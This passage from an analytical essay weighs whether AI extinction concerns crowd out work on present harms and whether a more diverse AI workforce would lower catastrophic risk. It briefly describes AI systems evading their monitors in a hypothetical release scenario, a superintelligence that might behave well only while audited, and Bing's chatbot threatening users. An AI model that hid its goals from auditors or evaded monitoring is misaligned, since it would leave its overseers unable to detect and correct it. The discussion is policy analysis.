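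Only the drop of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Study 3 didn't reproduce it. The published figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, so a drop as large as 0.42 is unlikely among Americans. Half of Study 2's participants were British, which might explain part of the difference.

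Participants in Study 3 consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Strangely, they rated the impact of both about equally, although they were supposed to imagine that each had occurred. Some may have found extinction too implausible to imagine as real.

These ratings don't measure how people behave when they have to choose. A participant can rate both extinction and discrimination nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for one hearing has to leave something out, and a foundation can't give the same money to both causes. The experiments also measured reactions to five headlines, while a legislator may hear about extinction from lobbyists, advisers and journalists for years. Legislators and funders know more about AI than most people, which could make them harder to distract, but they also have more reason to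 follow whatever their colleagues are discussing.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against the claim that existential risk distracts individuals from immediate harms, but leaves open whether it distracts institutions when they set agendas, funding and regulation. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible, which could happen without any member of the public becoming less worried. The immediate harms in Hoes and Gilardi's study included bias, misinformation and job losses, so their results are not direct evidence about support for diversity in hiring.

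### News coverage

Extinction did not dominate news about AI's dangers, at least up to late 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from 42,853 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these effects into six categories. Existential risks came fifth, behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, unsafe content and effects on people's thinking, but ahead of environmental risks.

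That period included the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, so the low ranking is informative. But the study left out most articles behind paywalls, which probably removed some of the newspapers that legislators read. It also ended two years before the warnings of September 2026 put extinction back on front pages. A ranking over the whole period can't show whether coverage of discrimination fell when coverage of extinction rose.

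A news outlet's politics affects which AI risks it covers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared outlets in six countries and looked more closely at the American ones. Right-leaning American outlets gave most coverage to malicious use of AI, and left-leaning ones to socioeconomic and environmental risks. They also cite a 2018 study of Britain, in which left-leaning outlets emphasised discrimination and privacy while right-leaning ones emphasised economics and national security. A later study of British headlines found no strong polarisation. If discrimination by AI becomes a left-wing subject, a change of government could set back efforts to address it more than talk about extinction would.

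### Money

Organisations that work on AI's present harms didn't immediately lose their funders after the risk of extinction from AI became news in 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the organisation another $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. It also gave DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. However, foundations often take months to approve a grant. The two organisations were also among the best known in the field, and smaller ones may have fared worse.

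Larger sums have followed. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, launched Humanity AI, a plan to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and culture, among other subjects. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a funder with roots in effective altruism, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. Both plans average about $8 million a month. But Humanity AI's figure covers a coalition's plans for many subjects, while Open Philanthropy's covers a single call for proposals, so comparing them doesn't show which concern gets more money overall, or how much, if any, will go towards diversifying the AI workforce.

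The sources of the money matter as much as the totals. If a donor who fears extinction would otherwise have funded pandemic research, her grants to AI safety take no money from AI ethics. But applicants from both fields may compete for the same grants from a government research agency. Bristow and colleagues also report a complaint that the alignment community has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. People are harder to share than donors, since a student can pursue only one doctorate at a time, but many of those students might otherwise have worked on search engines rather than AI ethics.

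The competition may be fiercest inside companies, where one executive can cut any team. In November 2022 Elon Musk, who had just bought Twitter, disbanded the ethics team that Rumman Chowdhury led. Four months later he signed the letter calling for a pause in AI development. He probably cut the team to save money rather than because existential risk had distracted him from ethics, since he was dismissing about half of Twitter's employees at the time. Companies also cut teams that work on catastrophic risk. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence, and it dissolved the team less than a year later.

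### The withdrawal of American diversity programmes

The United States offers a rough test of whether concern about existential risk displaces concern about diversity, because many institutions there gave up their diversity programmes within a few months. In January 2025, Donald Trump signed orders that ended such programmes in the federal government and required its contractors and grant recipients to certify that they ran no illegal ones. He called the programmes wasteful, discriminatory and contrary to merit. In April, the National Science Foundation began cancelling research grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on diversity and on misinformation.

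Meta ended its main diversity programmes shortly before Trump took office in January 2025, telling employees that law and policy were changing. Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups that February and cited its position as a federal contractor. Neither company said it needed the money for work on existential risk from AI.

The stated reasons for the cuts may not have been the real ones, but other evidence also suggests that fear of extinction didn't cause them. If it had, the institutions that feared extinction most should have led the cuts. Yet Meta, which was among the least worried of the big AI companies, cut its diversity programmes too. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had argued that current problems with AI deserved people's full attention.

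The Trump administration was also hostile to AI safety in 2025, and people on both sides of the distraction argument lost influence. On his first day Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which dealt with bias and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Wired reported in March that NIST, the government's standards institute, had removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with research partners.

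The timing is less clear-cut because some technology companies had already cut diversity staff during the layoffs of 2023, when extinction was in the news. The layoffs are enough to explain those cuts, but they would also hide any small effect of the extinction warnings. The American case therefore shows that diversity programmes can collapse for other reasons, but not that they have never lost money to work on existential risk.

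In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would study serious threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was closer to a transfer of attention, because an organisation with limited staff narrowed its work at the expense of a present harm. But the subject it set aside was bias in AI systems, not the make-up of the AI workforce, and the threats it kept were mostly matters of crime and national security.

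### Two camps or several disagreements

The distraction argument assumes that there are two competing sides. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the usual labels for them, "near-term" and "long-term", blur together four separate matters of degree: how advanced the AI systems are, when their effects occur, how certain those effects are, and how large they are. The table applies these distinctions to five problems, and only the first and fourth rows fit the usual two-sided picture.

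| Problem | AI systems | Timing of effects | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful arrests after false face matches | Existing | Immediate | Documented | Individuals |
| Biased software that entrenches inequality | Existing | Decades | Speculative | Large groups |
| A pathogen designed with AI | Existing or slightly better | Soon after release | Speculative | Possibly extinction |
| Loss of control over a superintelligence | Far more advanced | Unknown | Speculative | Extinction |
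| A homogeneous AI workforce | Any | Immediate and for decades | Numbers documented, effects disputed | Uncertain |

The two names also make people misread one another. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Nick Bostrom by citing a survey in which most experts didn't expect superintelligence soon. But Bostrom's case doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives, as Dafoe and Russell pointed out. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men disagree about how important and tractable work on the risk is now.

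Bristow and colleagues also object to the labels "safety" and "ethics". They argue that "safety" is misleading if it covers only extinction, because a biased police system is unsafe for the people it misidentifies, and that "ethics" is a misleading name for the other side because longtermism is itself an ethical view. They also list disagreements that cut across the supposed camps, such as whether companies should release their models openly and whether anyone can measure intelligence. Many people in both communities want stronger regulation and don't trust technology companies to police themselves.

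People in AI alignment tend to think that uncontrollable AI agents are a real prospect, while people in AI ethics tend to consider them very unlikely, and this affects how each would spend money. But when every opinion is identified with one side or the other, fewer people can vouch for an opponent. If a well-known critic of biased software endorses a safety test, her usual allies may take it seriously, but they are less likely to do so if they already regard her as a defector.

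*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose, from 24 kinds of AI risk, the three that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), the centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If the experts had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so even the most common choice had only about twice that share. This counts against the idea that everyone is preoccupied with one of two dangers, but there could still be camps, because the totals don't show which risks the same people chose together.

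### Mapping the research

Two studies have measured the gap between AI safety and AI ethics research. In one, Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. Of the 6,442 relevant papers, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both, so safety hasn't crowded out ethics, at least at these conferences.

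The study then labelled each author by the keywords in their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 27% had only safety papers, 22% had only ethics papers and 51% had some of each. This fits poorly with the study's best-known result, that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people from the same community. The study also gives separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%). All three figures are consistent if the calculation used just two groups, with about 47% of links joining two safety authors, 36% joining two ethics authors and 17% joining one of each. In that case, the mixed authors, who are the largest category, must have been put into one of the two groups or left out.

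The method also raises the figure. If two people write a safety paper together, it moves both towards the safety label. Co-authors will therefore tend to have the same label even if they have no preference for colleagues from their own field. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions that had randomly shuffled labels. But shuffling also removes the connection between labels and joint papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the method.

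Their warning that the two fields depend on a few fragile connections is even weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. Most of that concentration arises because a few people write papers with many others. The distance between researchers is more telling and suggests a modest separation. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

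Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined what the papers say about the other field. They took 1,775 ethics papers from two conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an existing collection, 35 laboratories and individual researchers, up to July 2025. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 for how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The scores sorted 3,536 papers into four kinds:

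| Kind of engagement | Papers | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 95.4% | Little discussion of the other field and little combination of ideas |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 72 papers | Concerns from both fields side by side, without discussing their disagreements |
| Critical bridging | 59 papers | Discussion of the disagreements and an attempt to solve a shared problem |
| Radical confrontation | 32 papers | Rejection of the other field's approach |

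Open hostility is rare in research papers. It was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%), as one would expect if the distraction argument comes mostly from the ethics side.

The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring can't distinguish refusal from irrelevance. For example, there is no particular reason to discuss longtermism in a paper on how to stop stickers from confusing a self-driving car. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, and agreement was at first moderate for engagement (0.48) and fair for combination (0.38), on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures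 aren't an independent check.

When the fields overlap, the shared subject is often whose values an AI system should follow. About a quarter of the critical bridging papers dealt with reward modelling, a safety technique for training systems on human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Hardly any of them shared technical work. None of the 59 dealt with protecting models against adversarial attacks, compared with one in five disengaged papers.

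Both studies began by dividing research into safety and ethics, so they can measure how far apart the two categories are but can't show that these are the right categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they assumed a binary for practical reasons and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", which tries to combine the two. Neither study tracked funding, so they can't show whether the two fields, whose researchers seldom write papers together, compete for the same grants or have separate funders and no reason to compete.

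### How diversity ended up on one side

Bristow and colleagues summarize the two camps' criticisms of each other. In their summary, the ethics camp criticizes the alignment camp for lacking diversity, but the alignment camp makes no matching complaint. Anyone who learns about the dispute from such exchanges will probably conclude that diversity is an ethics issue and extinction is a safety issue.

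That association is stronger because Gebru, Buolamwini and Margaret Mitchell are well known both for criticising the make-up of the field and for research on present harms, so readers easily treat the two causes as one. Opponents do the same when they dismiss both as politically one-sided "pet issues", a phrase that Bristow and colleagues record. Someone who fears extinction and dislikes both causes may then reject a recruitment scheme for women without asking how it would affect the risk.

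The mapping studies can reinforce this too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified ethics papers by conference, so a paper about who works in AI would count as ethics if it appeared at one of the two ethics conferences, even if it surveyed safety researchers. They found that words such as "disparity" and "injustice" appeared almost only in the ethics papers. Those words usually concern the people whom AI systems affect, not the people who build them. They leave it to others to study how researchers' disciplines shape each field.

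Hiring does not require separating the two concerns. An AI company's safety, fairness and advertising sales teams may all recruit from the same universities, and all three can be mostly male. The same money can also serve both concerns. If a foundation pays for 20 women from African universities to train as safety researchers, it moves no money from one concern to the other, so the distraction argument does not apply.

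## Whether diversity would reduce catastrophic risk

If greater diversity in AI research would reduce catastrophic risk, then training more women from African universities as safety researchers would make an AI catastrophe less likely, as well as making the profession fairer. The main reason to expect lower risk is that people who share the same assumptions tend to overlook the same dangers, and may not welcome a colleague who points one out. But a workforce can be mixed by gender and nationality and still share those assumptions. And even if diversity made one company more cautious, that company couldn't do much about its rivals.

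Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, say that the outcome of many, if not all, risk situations depends on how well human groups such as governments and scientific communities perform. That makes it plausible that diversity would reduce catastrophic risk, though a group can perform badly for many reasons besides who is in it.

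### A small field that defines the danger

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) apply a version of D to the people who study existential risk, not to those who build AI. They worked in the field themselves, at its Oxford and Cambridge centres. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers. Its proponents highly value becoming posthuman, want to maximise total well-being, and often put the far future ahead of the present.

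Cremer and Kemp think these values have shaped the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a world where people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association in which 90% of 760 respondents were men. These surveys show that the ideas are unusual, but neither sampled people who study existential risk, so they don't show how many of those researchers hold them.

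A field with unusual values could raise the risk by recommending the wrong policies. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, but he recommends research on aligning advanced AI rather than delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp observe that researchers on existential risk are often more willing to halt dangerous work in biology than in AI. They suspect this is because advanced AI is central to the techno-utopian future and experiments on dangerous viruses are not. People who didn't want that future might ask sooner whether anyone should build the technology. Stopping research is sometimes possible. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War, but a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research.

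Cremer and Kemp also worry that fear of extinction could justify dangerous emergency powers. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a launch. Bostrom has discussed making everyone wear cameras and microphones, in case some future invention lets a few people destroy civilisation. Cremer and Kemp expect ordinary citizens to reject most such measures, and they want citizens' assemblies to examine the field's proposals. These assemblies would give more people a say, but a government could set them up without changing who works in any laboratory.

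### Replies and changes since 2021

Effective altruists discussed the paper under a forum post also called *Democratising Risk*. One commenter complained that the paper tried to cover too much and often said there was a case without making it. The commenter also asked how a democratic process could include future generations, who can't vote. Another replied that the subjects were connected, so a useful critique had to be broad.

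A more substantial reply is that people can reject techno-utopian values and still put extinction first. Suppose someone wants 8 billion ordinary humans to live on Earth for another 100,000 years, and values a future life-year at only 1% of a present one. The future is then worth 8 trillion weighted life-years, 25 times the roughly 320 billion that people alive today have left. This person has no interest in posthumans but would still work hard to prevent extinction. This argument supports the field's priorities better than its remedies, because the same person might well prefer to ban advanced AI.

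Defenders can also say that people who care unusually strongly about the far future will naturally be over-represented in a small field that studies it, while other people dominate other fields. This argument is reasonable as long as the field only produces research, but it is less reassuring when the researchers advise governments, as Cremer and Kemp report some do.

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge centres held a workshop on pluralism, and 18 researchers signed the resulting *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023). They concede that the field is not yet pluralistic enough. They call for including neglected disciplines, such as anthropology and peace studies, and for more geographic, socio-economic, cultural, gender, racial and ability diversity. They also want more people to decide which research gets support, and they accept that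 these changes would bring more conflict and slower agreement.

Commenters objected that the statement doesn't specify which differences are welcome or how much of each. One pointed out that if all differences are a strength, the field should recruit homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Futerman answered that the difficulty of drawing a boundary is no reason to give up on pluralism. He is right, but a funder following the statement would still have to guess whether to hire an anthropologist from Oxford or a machine-learning engineer from Lagos.

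The field has published work by its critics, and in 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished their paper as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*. But the field's make-up has been slower to change. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,437 documents on global catastrophic and existential risk and found a gender imbalance, a concentration in the United States and Britain, and a small number of prolific authors. Kemp co-wrote the review, so it isn't an independent check on his earlier criticism, and it covers all such risks, not just AI.

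Attitudes toward stopping AI have changed faster than the makeup of the field. Signatories of the March 2023 open letter asked for a pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants an indefinite one. More capable AI systems are a more likely cause of this change than recruitment. This is some evidence against the idea that a narrow group could never have questioned whether to build the technology.

### How groupthink could silence a warning

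The psychologist Irving Janis made the term "groupthink" famous in 1972, in a book about foreign-policy failures such as the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. He thought a close-knit group was most at risk when it was under stress, cut off from outsiders and led by someone who made his own preference clear. He also listed similar social backgrounds and ideologies among the causes, which is why the theory bears on D. In an AI company, the process might go like this:

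1. The company recruits people who already believe that advanced AI is coming soon and that careful people like themselves should build it.
2. A rival is about to release a better model, and the chief executive lets everyone know that he wants to release theirs first.
3. An engineer finds that the model sometimes evades its monitors. Nobody else looks worried, so she doubts her own judgement and says little.
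4. Several colleagues have doubts too, but each takes the others' silence for agreement.
5. One of them finally objects. The others explain the problem away, and a manager keeps his memo from the chief executive.
6. The company releases the model without seriously considering a delay, and dismisses outside critics as ignorant or hostile.

People can silence themselves even when nobody has threatened them. Cremer and Kemp worried about losing their funding, and colleagues discouraged them from publishing. Several funders then wrote under the forum post that they would not hold the paper against the pair, and one commenter wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". If the colleagues were trying to protect the funders, the funders don't seem to have wanted it.

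Resignations can make the problem worse. When somebody like Jacob Coxon leaves an AI company over safety, the average level of worry among its staff falls, even though nobody who stays has changed their mind.

The evidence for groupthink is weaker than its fame suggests. Janis chose his cases knowing how they had turned out, and later experiments have not consistently found that close-knit groups make worse decisions. He also described a way to prevent groupthink without replacing a group's members. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy relied on many of the same advisers who had advised him badly on the Bay of Pigs invasion, nearly all of them white men. But this time he stayed away from some meetings, brought in outside experts and had his brother Robert challenge the group's assumptions.

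A review's procedure matters as well as its membership, because people who notice a flaw may not report it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people review a model and each has a 10% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they all think alike and so notice or miss it together, the chance that anyone notices is 10%. If their chances are independent, it rises to 65%. But if each person who notices has only a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that the company hears about the flaw falls to 18%, and most of the benefit of hiring people who think differently is lost.

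### What the Hong–Page theorem proves

Cremer and Kemp support their case with a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in 2004 that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. Hong and Page model a problem as a finite set of solutions, each with a value, and a single best solution x\*. A problem-solver is a rule φ that starts at a solution x and stops at a solution φ(x) that is at least as good. In a group, the members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem makes these assumptions:

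- No problem-solver reaches x\* from every starting point.
- At every solution except x\*, somebody available can move on, so φ(x) ≠ x for at least one φ.
- One problem-solver has a better average result than any other.

Hong and Page then draw problem-solvers at random from a population in which every type has some chance of selection and can appear many times. With probability one, there is a group size N₁ and a larger pool size N such that a group of N₁ randomly drawn problem-solvers outperforms a group of the N₁ individually best problem-solvers from a pool of N.

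In the following example, four solutions are worth 20, 40, 60 and 100. Ann is the better problem-solver, but she gets stuck at 60. Ben gets stuck at 20 and 40 but knows how to get from 60 to 100.

| Starting value | Ann alone | Ben alone | Two Anns | Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 40 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| 60 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
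| Average | 90 | 65 | 90 | 100 |

A large enough pool contains enough Anns to fill the whole group of top performers. That group does no better than a single Ann, while a large enough random group almost certainly includes a Ben.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that this makes the theorem trivial. The "best" group does worse because it consists of copies of one person, and employers don't hire that way. Suppose an employer is choosing two people from Ann, Ben and Cat, and Cat gets stuck at 20 but reaches 100 from 40 and 60. Cat's average is 80, so Ann and Cat are the two best individuals. Together they also always reach 100, so in this case the employer loses nothing by hiring purely on ability.

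Thompson also found a gap in the theorem. If two solutions have equal values, group members could move back and forth between them and never reach x\*, so the theorem must also assume that no two solutions have equal values. She also objected to drawing conclusions about people from such a model, and thought that the computer simulations Hong and Page published with it showed the benefits of randomness, not diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer later defended the diversity explanation. He, Patrick Grim and other colleagues also found that the result depends on the problem. When good solutions lie near other good solutions, so that skill on one part of the problem carries over to the next, groups of the best problem-solvers can outperform diverse ones.

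A second researcher adds the most when she can solve problems the first one can't, and her average score doesn't measure this. An AI company that ranks applicants by one test may therefore hire ten people who all fail on the same problems.

Two of the theorem's conditions are doubtful for AI risk. The first is that someone available can always improve on a solution that isn't the best. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, and then adding more people who don't know won't help. The second is that the group's members agree on which solutions are better. Cremer and Kemp's main complaint is that people disagree about which futures are good, so the theorem doesn't fit the disputes they care about most. They also use the theorem to predict that diversity would make forecasts of extinction more accurate, but it is about searching for a solution. The formula for a group's average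 forecast is more relevant to forecasting, and it too requires members to make different mistakes.

### Whether demographic diversity supplies the difference

The theorem doesn't refer to gender, race or nationality. Ann and Ben could be alike in all three and still have studied different subjects. D therefore needs evidence that demographic differences bring differences in method or belief, or change how a group deals with those differences.

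Studies that combine results from many workplace teams have generally found that varied professional backgrounds are associated with slightly better performance, and that the average effect of gender or racial diversity is close to zero. Cowgill and colleagues found that male programmers' errors were correlated with one another, which is more encouraging for the view that diversity would reduce catastrophic risk. However, those programmers were predicting maths scores, which is a different task from deciding whether a model is safe.

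A mixed group may also behave differently even if its members started with the same opinions. In an experiment published in 2006, the psychologist Samuel Sommers had six-person mock juries discuss the trial of a Black defendant. Juries with four white and two Black members discussed more of the facts and made fewer mistakes than all-white juries. The white jurors themselves made fewer mistakes in the mixed juries, so the Black jurors' own contributions can't explain the whole difference. But a trial with a Black defendant gives white jurors a particular reason to be careful in front of Black jurors, and researchers discussing whether a model evades its monitors might not have a similar reason.

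Recruitment can also remove the differences that D relies on. For example, a laboratory could hire from every country but take only people who expect superintelligence soon. Cremer and Kemp describe existential risk studies as unrepresentative in income, class, ideology, religion, gender and ethnicity, and say that analytic moral philosophers dominate its highest levels. An engineer who has investigated plane crashes might change that field's judgement more than another philosopher of a different nationality would.

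### Rivals and technical obstacles

A laboratory with a more representative staff would still face the same competitors. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan, who helped write the 2023 statement on extinction and gather signatures for it, think there is often a strong economic incentive to release AI systems without enough safety checks. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and insulted users after a rushed release. A more diverse team might have predicted the insults, but Microsoft would still have wanted to beat Google.

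Suppose five companies can each build a system that would cause a catastrophe, and each has an 80% chance of heeding a warning not to release it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one releases its system is 67%. If one company diversifies its staff and becomes 95% likely to heed the warning, that chance falls only to 61%. If all five make the same improvement, it falls to 23%. A regulator who could stop every release would reduce the risk further, whatever the make-up of the companies.

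The strongest argument for D also rests on these numbers. If diversity made staff across the industry more willing to support common rules, it could have a much larger effect than one careful company. Critch and Krueger made a similar argument, that diverse stakeholders could weaken the incentive to race. But a more international staff won't necessarily produce an agreement between governments, and a company that loses customers to competitors for a year may return to its old behaviour.

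Some safety problems may not depend on who works on them. If a proof that a system will obey its operators contains an error, a mathematician of any nationality with the right training can find it. But people choose which problems to study and what counts as success. A team may prove that a model follows its instructions and never ask what happens when the person giving them is a dictator. Diversity is more likely to help with these choices than with checking the proof, and it will help only if the new researchers ask different questions.

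### Whether fixing present problems lowers extinction risk

A related claim would give people with either concern a reason to work together, even if the workforce stayed the same. Brauner and Chan argue that AI's present harms and the risk of extinction have some of the same causes. Developers don't know how to make AI systems behave exactly as they intend, and competition and weak accountability encourage them to release the systems anyway.

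Their strongest example is software meant to direct health care to the patients who needed it most. It estimated need from the cost of a patient's past care, which was easier to measure. Because of institutional racism, hospitals had spent less on Black patients, so the software underestimated how much care they needed. Researchers fear that a far more powerful system might also pursue a measurable substitute for what its developers want, with disastrous results. People who learn to catch bad measures in hospitals could gain methods and habits that later help with such systems.

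The similarity is limited because a superintelligence might recognise an audit and behave well until it is over. Hospital software doesn't do this, so researchers can check it by comparing its scores with patients' actual illnesses. An auditor with ten years' experience of hospital software would know why measures go wrong but might not know how to test a system that hides its goals.

Fixing a present harm from AI may not reduce the risk of extinction. Microsoft and IBM made their facial recognition software work better on darker-skinned women, with no obvious effect on that risk. Some fixes could even increase it. For example, developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, partly to make them less offensive. This training also makes the chatbots more useful and easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for more powerful systems.

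Whether a policy serves both aims therefore depends on its details. Brauner and Chan propose that governments monitor large uses of computing power, which might reveal an attempt to build superintelligence. But this monitoring would probably have missed one of their own examples, the Dutch tax authority's risk profiles, because software of that kind needs little computing power. Those profiles contributed to false fraud accusations that pushed tens of thousands of families into poverty.

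Brauner and Chan's proposal for independent audits is more promising. The same law could give outsiders access to a company's systems, protect them from retaliation and require the company to fix the problems they find. One auditor could test for racial bias and another for attempts by a system to escape human control. Roytburg and Miller see similar overlaps in research. Ethics researchers want automated decisions that the people affected can understand, and safety researchers want to know what happens inside a model. The two groups could share some tools even if they never agree about the risk of extinction. Brauner and Chan accept, however, that work on present harms sometimes differs from work on preventing extinction.

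### Recruitment schemes and scientific panels

Some organisations already try to widen recruitment into AI safety. The ILINA Program in Nairobi trains African researchers, and Athena, a mentoring scheme, helps women enter technical alignment research. These schemes can easily count their participants and the jobs they get, but some of those people would have entered the field anyway. Comparing applicants a scheme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected would give a better idea of its effect.

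Even a scheme that clearly brings in new people might not make AI safer. A company could test that part of D by planting faults in a model and comparing how many faults differently composed teams find. Anthropic showed that the basic method is practical in 2025, when it trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth had less access than the others to the model and its training data. The exercise didn't compare teams by gender or nationality, but it suggests that access can matter a great deal regardless of who is on the team.

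In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and the rules also ask for expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders. The rules don't require a range of opinions about catastrophic risk, so in principle all 40 members could hold the same view of it.

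The panel's reports cover only non-military AI and are not supposed to tell governments what to do. Members with unusual backgrounds may therefore help the panel describe a danger better without gaining any power to prevent it, and they can't use the panel to examine autonomous weapons.

Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose first full edition was published in January 2025. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated advisers for that edition. This brings in many nationalities, but a government may nominate someone who shares its views. The report discusses both bias and loss of control in its chapter on malfunctions. Nobody can yet tell whether its mixed panel judged the dangers better than a narrower one would have, because no narrower panel answered the same questions and most of the dangers the report describes haven't happened.
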